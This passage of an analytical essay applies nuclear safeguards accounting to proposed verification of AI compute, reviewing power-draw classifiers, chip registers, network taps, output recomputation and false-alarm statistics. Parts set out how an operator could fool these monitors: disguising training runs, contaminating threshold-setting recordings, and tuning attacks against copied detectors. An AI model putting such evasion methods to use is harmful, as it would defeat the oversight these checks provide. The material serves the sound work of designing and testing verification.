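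Finding too much plutonium was apparently harmless in this case, but the operator's estimate had left out up to 31 kg. If someone had taken 8 kg of that during the clean-up, the workers would still have recovered far more than they expected, and the result would not have looked like a loss.

### Patience and delay

Lyman argues that the agency is too reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations and has therefore left some open for years or even decades. The detection goal for fresh plutonium is one month, but it took two and a half years to bring MUF at the Tokai fuel plant below 10 kg *after* the dispute became public.

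Kuperman and colleagues accept that inspectors who announce a possible diversion may well be raising a false alarm, but that if they wait until they are sure, they may miss their own deadline. Frequent alarms interrupt production, and experience suggests that operators may start to ignore them or even switch the detection system off.

Carlson argues for patience because the Security Council deals with threats to international peace, which makes reporting a state to it a grave step. A state may have failed to declare something because of a misunderstanding or because its regulator was badly trained, so the agency should seriously investigate any reasonable explanation before reaching a negative conclusion. The cases above support this. If the board had reported Japan in 1994 because of the 69 kg, it would have accused a country whose missing plutonium was mostly stuck inside its equipment.

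However, Carlson is discussing when to accuse a state, while Lyman's strongest examples are about how long it takes to find out what happened. The agency can press for quick access even if it is slow to accuse. At Tokai, it needed PNC to open some glove boxes, and it could have asked any operator to do that without alleging anything.

The size of a discrepancy is also a poor guide to how hard the agency should pursue it. In 2011 inspectors at a laboratory in Tehran found a discrepancy of 19.8 kg of natural uranium, which was still not fully resolved in early 2013. Kuperman and colleagues cite this as a case of suspected diversion. The amount was only 0.2% of a significant quantity, far less by that measure than the plutonium at Tokai. It mattered because the uranium came from past conversion experiments, in a country whose nuclear programme the agency already had reasons to question.

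Delay can also make a discrepancy harder to resolve. Tokai's system had a 15% measurement error, so it could have excluded the loss of 8 kg with 95% confidence only while the hold-up was below about 32 kg. Above that, the glove boxes had to be opened. If PNC had cleaned them out whenever the hold-up approached 30 kg, it could have answered the agency's question with its own system. By 1994 the hold-up was more than twice that much, and answering the question required closing the plant and a $100 million refit.

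## What monitors of AI compute would measure, and their known error rates

No international body inspects AI data centres, so AI has no case histories like those of Tokai and Sellafield. There are proposals for monitoring AI compute, and since late 2025 a few small experiments have measured how often a monitor would raise a false alarm. Two of the experiments on power monitoring used a single chip, and one used only simulated data.

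### Why compute, and what inspectors would check

Compute is the calculation that AI chips perform, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a question. Between October 2023 and January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. NVIDIA's A100 chip can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format common in AI. At that rate, one chip would need about 10,000 years to reach the reporting threshold, and 10,000 chips would need about a year.

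A project that needs so many chips gives inspectors something physical to look for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that the narrow supply chain for AI chips makes them easier to track than secret data centres. They also note that the size of a training run is sometimes a rough guide to the resulting model's risk. Better algorithms make this guide less reliable because they achieve the same abilities with less compute.

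Scher and Thiergart give inspectors three tasks. The first is to locate the AI chips. The second is to verify that nobody is using known chips for a training run above an agreed size. The third, if countries test each other's models for dangerous abilities, is to verify that the results are authentic, which includes checking that the tested model is the one in use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem differently, into checking that declared uses of compute are as described and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A power meter in a declared data centre cannot reveal a secret data centre, just as a material balance for a declared plant cannot reveal a secret plant.

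### Counting and locating chips

For a chip count, inspectors compare the operator's register with the chips they find in the building, and list any that are missing or not on the register. Chips are separate objects, so counting them is like counting fuel assemblies at a reactor, and the expected discrepancy is zero. Honest discrepancies would come from clerical mistakes, chips in transit and failed chips that somebody replaced without updating the register.

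A chip could also report its location by exchanging messages with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 km away. A slow network can make an honest chip seem further away than it is but never nearer, so the only error for an honest chip is a failure to confirm its declared location. Scher and Thiergart's executive summary gives no error rate for counts or for location checks.

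*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) takes the idea of a chip register from nuclear safeguards. It examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for an AI counterpart to each. The counterpart to the physical inventory listing, a plant's itemised list of its nuclear material, is a confidential report of all the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now because it requires an authority that can compel companies to report. A shared database of public information about AI is much easier, since researchers could build one without anybody's permission.

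Krawec also recommends the IAEA's practice of cross-checking what a state reports against inspections and public sources, but does not carry over the IAEA's statistics. Krawec explains that the IAEA uses each inventory listing to calculate a material balance, whereas the proposed AI version includes only the list. The main text gives no detection or false-alarm probability for any of the tools.

A complete register shows how much computation a data centre could have done, but not what it did. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a record of what the chips did, inspectors verify it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors therefore need a way to tell one kind of work from another.

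### Classifying work by its power draw

During inference, data pass through the model in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's internal numbers, and then an update, which changes them. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used sensors built into NVIDIA chips to record nine signals once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. A random forest, a program that takes a vote among many decision trees, then classified each 30-second stretch as training or not. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip. An inspector could own such a probe and would not have to trust the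 chip's own readings. A random forest sorted the probe's five-second recordings into training, inference and work unrelated to AI.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a probe on one H200, but to test whether the chip was doing what the operator had declared. Kimpson trained an isolation forest, the method that Shoman and colleagues tried on a simulated reprocessing plant, using only recordings of declared work (reading prompts, generating text and idling). It then flagged anything that looked different from those recordings.

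All three need a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter for a whole facility. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls at the same rate. The study tested a program that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, on simulated data only.

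| Experiment | Sample | False positives | Training detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari, built-in sensors | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 3.06% of 30-second windows | 98.9% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | 930 five-second recordings, one chip | At most about 7% (implied) | 94–100% |
| Kimpson, current probe | 23.4 hours, one chip | 0.6% of five-second windows (generating text), 0.1% (idle) | All 188 episodes |
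| Kimpson and colleagues, facility meter | 200 simulated five-minute traces for each case | 1%, set in advance | 96–100% |

The 7% in the second row is an upper limit. Gargiulo and Kulp's program was right about 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, so it made about 30 mistakes in 930 recordings. The false-positive rate among the 420 recordings of other work would be about 7% if every mistake was other work classified as training, and zero if none were.

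These rates apply to short windows. A chip that ran only inference all day would produce 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, and at Rahman and Tajdari's rate about 88 of them would look like training. The errors may also cluster, so that some inference programs set off the alarm constantly and others never do.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 97.4% of the time when it reported training. That figure implies that slightly more than half of their windows were training. If only one window in 1,000 were training, only about 3% of the classifier's reports of training would be right. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can move the threshold without retraining the classifier. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false positives than a cloud company that doesn't want to flag its customers.

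### How firm the low rates are

Kimpson set the threshold as a nuclear inspector does, by choosing a false-alarm probability of 5% in advance. The threshold was the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate set of honest recordings. On the test day, only 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows exceeded it.

Kimpson traces the gap to the recordings used to set the threshold. The idle chip happened to look less typical on the day of those recordings, which pushed the threshold up. If Kimpson had swapped the two days' idle recordings, the test would have flagged at least 9% of the idle windows. Because the threshold was based on so few recordings, the true false-positive rate could be well above or below the chosen 5%.

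Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three of the last five windows were flagged, so that a single flagged window would not trigger one. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it detected training a median of three seconds after the training began. But the chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours. It generated text for less than half an hour, and although the monitor raised no alarms in that time, a period that short is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day. Kimpson would have needed about three days of text generation without an alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below one a day.

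Kimpson and colleagues chose the 1% false-alarm rate for the facility meter and set its threshold on simulated honest traces. The rate holds in a real data centre only if the centre's power draw resembles the simulation. They took the training part of the simulation from published research, but they wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measurements.

With a 1% false-alarm probability per five-minute window, the meter would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried a sequential test. Like the power-one test for material balances, it limits the total false-alarm probability however long it runs, provided that errors in successive windows are independent. They set that limit at 0.1% and simulated 2,000 honest days. Three of them (0.15%) produced a false alarm, which is consistent with the limit.

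### Honest work that raises an alarm

Reading a prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does, whereas generating text mostly keeps its memory busy. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their classifier, and Kimpson tried both on new recordings. One classified every recording of prompt reading as training. The other did so for only 2.4%, but it missed some real training that the first caught. According to Kimpson, an inspector could not have predicted from either version's training which result to expect. An accuracy figure from one laboratory may therefore not hold in another, even when both use the same type of chip and probe.

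Kimpson's own method avoids this problem only if inspectors have recorded every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. It would also flag the work of a new product that an operator forgot to declare.

Signals also drift over time. A monitor whose reference was about four minutes of text generation from one day flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same session. Recording the reference over several days largely solved this for text generation. The simulated facility also includes drift in the rhythm of training, because real runs slow down when chips overheat or the network is congested. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of steady runs but only 59% of runs whose rhythm varied slightly.

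Other equipment can also produce the kind of rhythm that a facility meter detects. Kimpson and colleagues found that the A100's own power controller causes a slow oscillation whenever the load varies. Servers that only read prompts, or that process large batches of requests together, may also work in a regular cycle. They suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each facility, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves.

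A classifier's alarm means that it has labeled the work as training, rightly or wrongly, while an alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work differs from the declaration. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards.

The monitor can also fail by missing training, which is harder to notice. With one faulty set of reference recordings, it raised no alarms and so missed all 188 training episodes. Kimpson therefore recommends occasionally running known training to check that the monitor detects it, much as nuclear inspectors test a plant's laboratory with standard samples.

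### How much compute a power reading implies

An agreement might limit the amount of compute as well as its kind. Inspectors could not read that amount from an electricity meter, because the energy needed for one operation varies too much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy on A100 chips. In one 16-bit format it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Across all the formats they tried, the operation that used the most energy took 25 times as much as the one that used the least. An idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

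They then calculated how much undeclared work a power reading could not rule out if inspectors also knew the declared number format. In the worst case, it is between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for the declared format. (The figure can exceed one because the chip runs some other formats faster.) It falls to 0.059 only if inspectors also re-run the declared work on their own hardware, know the chip's clock speed, and make assumptions about what any hidden work looked like. Inspectors have no reliable way to determine the clock speed today.

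This range is a worst-case limit with no probability attached, so it can't be compared with σ_MUF or a false-alarm rate. It already assumes a perfect meter, and most of the uncertainty comes from converting energy into operations, so better instruments would not reduce the uncertainty as they do at a plutonium plant.

### Tapping the network

Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that generate text, so inspectors could also monitor the cables between chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps that would record a short code for each piece of traffic. The code reveals nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if anybody altered the data later. Inspectors would pick pieces of traffic at random, and the operator would have to supply the original data to a secure computer that re-runs the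 work and compares the results.

A mismatch could occur without cheating, either from a memory error caused by a cosmic ray or from checking software that mishandles an unusual case. How often either would happen is unknown. Baker and colleagues list network traffic analysis among the unsolved research problems, and their summary gives no error rate for it.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

An inspector can re-run declared work by giving the same model the same question and checking whether the answer matches. Often it does not, even if the operator is honest, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, each small number disappears in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, the total is 1.01. AI chips add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software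 and how many other requests they are handling.

A tiny difference can change one word of a model's answer, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, set to choose the most likely word every time, received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

The method tolerates such differences up to a limit. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the inspector uses the same random numbers, more than 98% of the tokens usually match. Where they differ, the inspector measures how far the total for the operator's token falls below the highest total on the inspector's computer. The average shortfall over many tokens is the test statistic, and the inspector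 sets its threshold from the results of honest hardware.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated about a million tokens from each model under each of nine set-ups. Five set-ups were honest, with different chips or software, and four contained a deliberate fault. They scored the method on how well it separates honest from faulty output when false positives are limited to 1%, with 1 being a perfect score. The method scored above 0.999 after 300 tokens when the operator had compressed the model to 4-bit numbers, which cuts costs. Subtler faults took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

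The test was less sensitive when it had to allow for more variation among honest results. For the largest model, it could reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words when the operator and inspector used the same type of chip, but not when the range of honest results covered two types.

In one honest set-up, which used different software, the largest model's errors were about as large as those from one of the deliberate faults. Karvonen and colleagues left this set-up out of their main results, arguing that users have to decide which differences are acceptable. That is reasonable, but it means the 1% applies only to set-ups that someone has agreed to treat as normal. An honest operator with other software could fail the test far more often.

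Engineers can also make a model's answers reproducible. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to do this by checking answers as they are generated and going back when a check fails. Operators could turn it on only for tasks that need it, such as audits. Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact comparison is possible when both sides have identical hardware and software, but they expect statistical tests to remain necessary because real data centres use a mixture of both.

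Recomputation could also help authenticate evaluations, since it can show whether answers came from the declared model. Scher and Thiergart propose that both countries run the tests in a protected area of the chip that accepts only code both have approved. In their summary, they give no error rate for this and warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. The figures from *DiFR* do not apply to re-running part of a training run, because Karvonen and colleagues tested only inference.

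### What the proposals say about false alarms

Scher and Thiergart's summary discusses how feasible each mechanism is but sets no target for false alarms or detection. They propose the kind of check that Kimpson tested, in which inspectors compare a chip's activity with a recorded baseline. As Kimpson notes, they don't specify how often to investigate an alarm or how finely to define each type of work. They say only that the activity should be "sufficiently close" to the baseline, and Kimpson's 5% rule is one way to quantify that.

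In their summary, Baker and colleagues expect features built into the chips to leave the smallest margins of error in the long run, but they do not say how small. Their report includes an appendix on how to act on ambiguous findings. They rely mainly on redundancy, with six largely independent sources of evidence that range from chip security to whistleblowers. If an alarm from any one source can start an investigation, however, the overall chance of a false alarm grows with the number of sources, as it does with the number of tests inspectors run on one material balance.

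Cankaya takes false alarms most seriously. He warns that the agreement would "quickly collapse under false positives" if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that a cheat could pass off a violation as a malfunction if they dismissed faults too easily. Cankaya wants developers to find the typical causes of false positives by testing the system before anyone relies on it. He also wants the parties to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends by attributing each mismatch to error or malice, and asks readers of the draft what such a procedure could borrow from nuclear, chemical and biological verification.

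The draft's list of requirements says that the equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and be ready within weeks or months, but it includes no target error rate. In arguing for deterrence, Cankaya weighs the gain from cheating against the chance and consequences of being caught, much as Avenhaus did for nuclear inspections, but leaves out the harm from false alarms.

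That harm could be large at the scale Cankaya describes, with millions of workloads to screen every day. If inspectors checked one million workloads a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, an honest operator would face about one false alarm a day. At the 1% rate that Karvonen and colleagues used to judge their method, the operator would face about 10,000 a day.

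## Applying the accountancy method to AI compute

An inspectorate for AI compute could set its error rates by following the steps of nuclear accountancy in order, from deciding what amount matters to deciding who investigates an alarm. Several proposals already include some of these steps. The figures for data centres below are invented, as is the way the steps are combined, except where a named source proposes it.

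### A ledger for compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all the work its chips do, in chip-hours, and record who ran it, on which type of chip and with what data. The company would publish a breakdown of its compute use, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. In the paper's example, 64% of the compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and 7% is idle. Each disclosure would list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and give an estimated error rate. The IAEA's model agreement similarly calls for a statement of the amount of material unaccounted for and its limits of accuracy.

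Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI development, except switching the chips off, needs accounts like these. Without them, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

The ledger is the counterpart of a plant's book inventory. To draw up a balance, inspectors also need a figure of their own, from meters or network taps:

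unaccounted compute = measured compute − compute in the ledger

A positive result means the chips did more work than the company recorded. A company can hide a training run in the same two ways a diverter can hide missing plutonium. It can leave the run out of the ledger and let the excess pass as measurement error (diversion into MUF), or it can record the run as something else, such as serving customers (diversion into D). In the second case, the balance doesn't reveal the run, so inspectors have to check the ledger entries.

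The idle share, which covers spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that have not started work, also needs checking. A company could adjust it to make the ledger agree with the number of chips, much as a plant operator can adjust an unverified waste figure.

### Six decisions to make in advance

1. **Goal quantity.** How much undeclared compute must the system be able to detect? Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, lists this among the questions that governments will argue about.
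2. **Detection time.** How soon must the alarm come? Daley notes that detecting a run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".
3. **Measurement error.** How large is the standard deviation of a site's balance, and how much of the error do different sites share?
4. **False-alarm probability.** How many false alarms a year can the whole system tolerate? The inspectorate then divides that number among all the sites, periods and types of test.
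5. **Thresholds and detection probabilities.** These follow from the first four by calculation. The inspectorate publishes the detection probability even where it is low.
6. **Response.** Who investigates an alarm, what access do they get, and what happens if they find a violation? Daley and Cankaya both want the parties to agree on this beforehand, though Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve because the question is partly political.

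An inspectorate that started by picking a convenient threshold would also be setting a goal quantity and a detection probability, without knowing their values.

### One site for one month

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity on average. In 30 days it delivers

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds = 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

Let the goal quantity be 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of this total. Inspectors can measure the total with a standard deviation of 5%, or 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company's own entries are exact. At an α of 5%, the alarm threshold is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula used for a material balance gives a detection probability of

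Φ(1.93 − 1.645) = 61%

A company that left 10^25 operations out of its ledger would therefore escape detection about two times in five. To detect the omission 95% of the time, inspectors would have to reduce the error from 5% to 2.9%.

If the company used the whole site for the hidden run, the run would take less than three days, so a monthly balance would be too slow. A daily balance would easily detect the run. If the company recorded those days as idle, each day's excess would be about 20 standard deviations.

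The 5% is optimistic for present instruments. If the A100 measurements by Kimpson and colleagues applied to this site, inspectors with a power meter and all the extra information the researchers considered still could not rule out 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations a month. If inspectors knew only the declared number format, the figure would be between 1.1 × 10^26 and 3.0 × 10^26, at least as much as the site's declared work.

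Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. The effect on detection depends on whether the 6% is a standard deviation or an upper limit on what a company could hide. If it is a standard deviation, an auditor would have a 48% chance of detecting the goal quantity of 10^25. If it is an upper limit, a company could hide at most 6.2 × 10^24 at this site, which is below the goal quantity, but a company with ten such sites could hide 6.2 × 10^25, or about six goal quantities. An auditor who publishes an error rate should therefore state which of the two it is.

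False entries need a different check. If the company records the 10^25 operations as customer service, they make up 9.6% of the ledger. Suppose inspectors pick entries at random, in proportion to the compute each one used, and re-run them. If re-running always exposes a false entry, checking 30 entries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each check also has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest company would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 entries. To reduce that to 5%, inspectors would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% per entry.

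### Ten sites and five hundred

Suppose a company runs ten such sites and inspectors test only the total. If the sites share a measurement error, for instance because inspectors use the same conversion from energy to operations at every site, the standard deviation is 5% of the total, or 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The chance of detecting 10^25 hidden operations then falls from 61% to 7%, barely above the 5% probability of a false alarm. If the errors are independent between sites, the chance of detection is 15%. At Rokkasho too, the measurement error grows with throughput while the amount inspectors aim to detect stays fixed.

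When the sites share a calibration error, inspectors can detect hidden work better by comparing the sites. An excess at one site stands out if the other nine show the same small error. But if a company spreads the hidden work evenly over all ten, the result looks exactly like a calibration error, as it does when a plutonium thief takes the same amount in every period from the first day.

With many sites, false alarms become the main constraint. If 500 sites like the one above each close a balance every month, inspectors run 6,000 tests a year. At an α of 5%, they get 300 false alarms. The table shows what happens to the chance of detecting 10^25 at one site in one month if they tolerate fewer:

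| False alarms a year | α for each test | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 5% | 61% |
| 60 | 1% | 35% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.017% | 5% |

If the inspectorate can tolerate only one false alarm a year, the test is almost useless. Inspectors would need either more precise measurements or a second stage that clears most honest sites cheaply. Suppose every site also stores data from a second kind of instrument, with an independent error of 3%, and inspectors evaluate those data only for the 300 or so balances that fail the first test. If they set the second threshold so that one false alarm a year remains, the chance of detection is 42%, compared with 5% for the first test alone. Using only the second instrument on all 6,000 balances, with the same limit on false alarms, would give 36%.

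The sites would have to collect the second set of data all the time, because nobody could go back and measure last month's compute.

### Nothing left to measure again

Plutonium still exists after a fuel plant closes its material balance. At Tokai, for example, the operator eventually removed the powder from the glove boxes. Inspectors of AI compute can recount the chips, but completed operations leave no material to measure, so if a balance shows an excess of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, inspectors can examine only records.

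An error in measuring a plant's closing inventory appears with the opposite sign in the next balance. A compute balance starts from zero every month, so later balances don't correct an underestimate, and a persistent calibration error biases every month's balance in the same direction.

Cankaya designs the network taps with this in mind. Inspectors can request a sample of the stored data at any later date and examine it with software that did not exist when the work ran. In this respect compute may be easier to check than plutonium, because inspectors can use a complete record of a computation to repeat it exactly, or nearly so, but cannot use the record of a weighing to measure the same plutonium again. This advantage depends on the operator recording everything and keeping the records.

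### Errors that the operator can choose

The detection formula assumes that measurement errors are random. A plutonium thief does not know whether this year's errors will hide the theft or exaggerate it. An operator of AI chips has much more control. In the power study by Kimpson and colleagues, the operator sets everything that makes the energy per operation vary. A cheater runs the declared work with as little energy as possible, so that it draws less power than honest work might, and uses the difference for hidden work. A detection probability would therefore be misleading, and inspectors should instead report the largest amount of hidden work that they cannot rule out.

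An operator may also be able to influence the threshold. Kimpson tested this by adding 18 windows of training to the 340 honest windows used to set the current probe's threshold. The added windows made up about 5% of the enlarged set, matching the chosen α, and the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training. Honest work raised no extra alarms, and ordinary training still set the monitor off more than 99% of the time, so a test with a known training run would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recordings and test the monitor with work that closely resembles what they fear. A stricter α makes this attack easier, since an operator would need to contaminate only about 1% of the recordings to corrupt a 1% threshold.

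Errors may not be independent even when the operator is honest. Across five days, Kimpson's monitor flagged 5 of 850 windows of text generation, and each flagged window was the first of its run. A false-alarm rate per hour would then depend on how often the operator restarts the software. Inspectors who know about this pattern can ignore the first few seconds of each run, but they would then have to make sure that nobody hides work in those seconds.

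However, hiding work can take much more compute. In simulations of a facility power meter, Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising training. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93 to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

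That extra compute would show up in the balance. At the example site, a cheater who wanted the benefit of 10^25 operations would have to hide at least 1.93 × 10^25, which raises the balance test's chance of detection from 61% to 98%. If large training runs require as large a proportion of extra compute, the two imperfect monitors are much stronger together than alone.

### A goal quantity that shrinks

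The significant quantity of plutonium has been 8 kg since the 1970s, but the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling because developers find better algorithms and data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and used it to estimate that this compute requirement falls about sixfold a year. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, so the rate may differ between abilities.

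If 10^25 FLOP is the right goal today, a sixfold yearly reduction has these effects at the example site:

| Time from now | Compute for the same ability | Chance of detection (α = 5%) | Error needed to keep 61% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 10^25 | 61% | 5% |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^24 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.1% |

Cochran considered the IAEA's significant quantities about eight times too large. At this rate, a compute goal would be too large by the same factor after about 14 months. An inspectorate that kept its original goal could still correctly report a detection probability of 61%, but that figure would no longer be relevant.

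Smaller sites would also begin to matter. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A group of 5,000 of the chips in the example would need 58 days to do 10^25 operations, but after a year of such progress it could match the result in about ten days. Monitoring more sites would require more tests, which would mean either more false alarms or stricter thresholds.

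Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A rule covering only runs above 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order, would not have covered them.

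*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some of these agreements would let companies publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the largest ones may have used more compute. backslashN's objection still has force, because the goal has to reflect the compute a dangerous model would need, not what the largest model used.

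An agreement could limit a measure of ability instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms would not make such a limit obsolete in the same way, because they also lower the loss. Kaplan is interested in shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Inspectors would also need access to the model, which they do not need when metering power.

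Daley defends training compute as a near-term indicator, because a large run is a visible industrial event, but not as a permanent one. A goal quantity in the accountancy method therefore needs an expiry date. With a sixfold yearly reduction, a goal reviewed every three months would be out of date by a factor of at most about 1.6.

### Automatic penalties or human investigation

An agreement could attach penalties directly to the alarms. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a blog post, proposes something like this for AI agents. The scheme would apply a material balance to each agent's identity, abilities and descent from earlier agents, with statistical alarm thresholds. If logging failed for too long, the agent's trusted status would decline automatically.

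Speed is the main argument for automation. The example site could finish a hidden run in three days, whereas inspectors and the operator argued for years about the powder at Tokai. An automatic rule is also harder for a powerful country or company to influence.

Penalizing operators for every alarm would punish many honest ones. With monthly tests at an α of 5%, nearly half of the honest sites would incur at least one penalty a year. If one of the 500 sites cheated in one month of the year, only about one alarm in 500 would come from cheating. Kimpson adds that a mistake or a necessary change of plan could also set off his monitor, so an alarm should lead to an investigation.

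Missing records are a better trigger for automatic consequences than statistical excesses. An operator has much more control over whether it keeps its records than over measurement error, although records can also be lost when disks fail. Cankaya makes a similar distinction. An operator that cannot produce data matching the stored code fails the check outright, but if the data match and re-running them gives a different result, somebody has to find out why.

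Automatic steps also make sense after a statistical alarm if they take little effort and can be reversed. The system could order the site to preserve all its data, or it could evaluate the stored readings from a second instrument within hours. People would decide on any step that treats the operator as a suspect. Daley wants a rapid procedure for challenging a party, followed by graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

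Faults also create a risk that does not arise in a plutonium balance. Cankaya notes that a dishonest inspector could make its computer produce a wrong result on purpose, and that each such fault could leak one bit of the operator's secrets. He therefore wants the parties to agree on a maximum fault rate, above which the inspecting side also comes under suspicion.

### What to publish

The IAEA keeps its detection targets internal, whereas Dean and Larsen want companies' error rates to be public and false reports to carry legal risk. Krawec thinks companies would accept compulsory hardware lists more readily if the lists stayed confidential, and considers voluntary public summaries of compute use more feasible for now.

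Publishing α and the threshold gives a cheater limited help, because the cheater still cannot predict the direction of the next month's error. At the example site, a company that knew the threshold could calculate that hiding 1.9 × 10^24 operations a month carries a 10% risk of an alarm each month. At that rate, it would reach 10^25 hidden operations in the sixth month. By then, if the monthly errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 47%, compared with 26% for an honest site.

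A classifier's exact settings are more sensitive. Cankaya points out that a cheater can secretly test an attack on a copy of the monitoring equipment. With those settings, an operator could keep adjusting a disguised training run until the copy stopped flagging it. Kimpson's evasion strategies did not adapt to the monitor in this way, so his detection rates do not cover this threat.

The goal quantity, the permitted number of false alarms and the detection probability can therefore be public, while the details of the detector stay secret. Daley suggests a similar division, in which a panel that both sides trust runs the sensitive tests and publishes its conclusions with uncertainty ranges. Outsiders would still have to trust the panel, as they have to trust the IAEA.

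### Who decides how much error is tolerable

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept and how much spying the inspections would allow. Daley emphasises that neither came from seismology. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

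If instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose among the 100 at random, the two offers can be compared directly. Inspectors would have had a 27% chance of reaching at least one test with three inspections, and a 53% chance with seven. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first. Even with perfect figures, each government would still have had to judge whether 27% was enough.

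People can also use technical uncertainty for political ends. A country might have been able to muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the test ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and how much a cheater risked. Daley expects the same dispute over compute, with opponents presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

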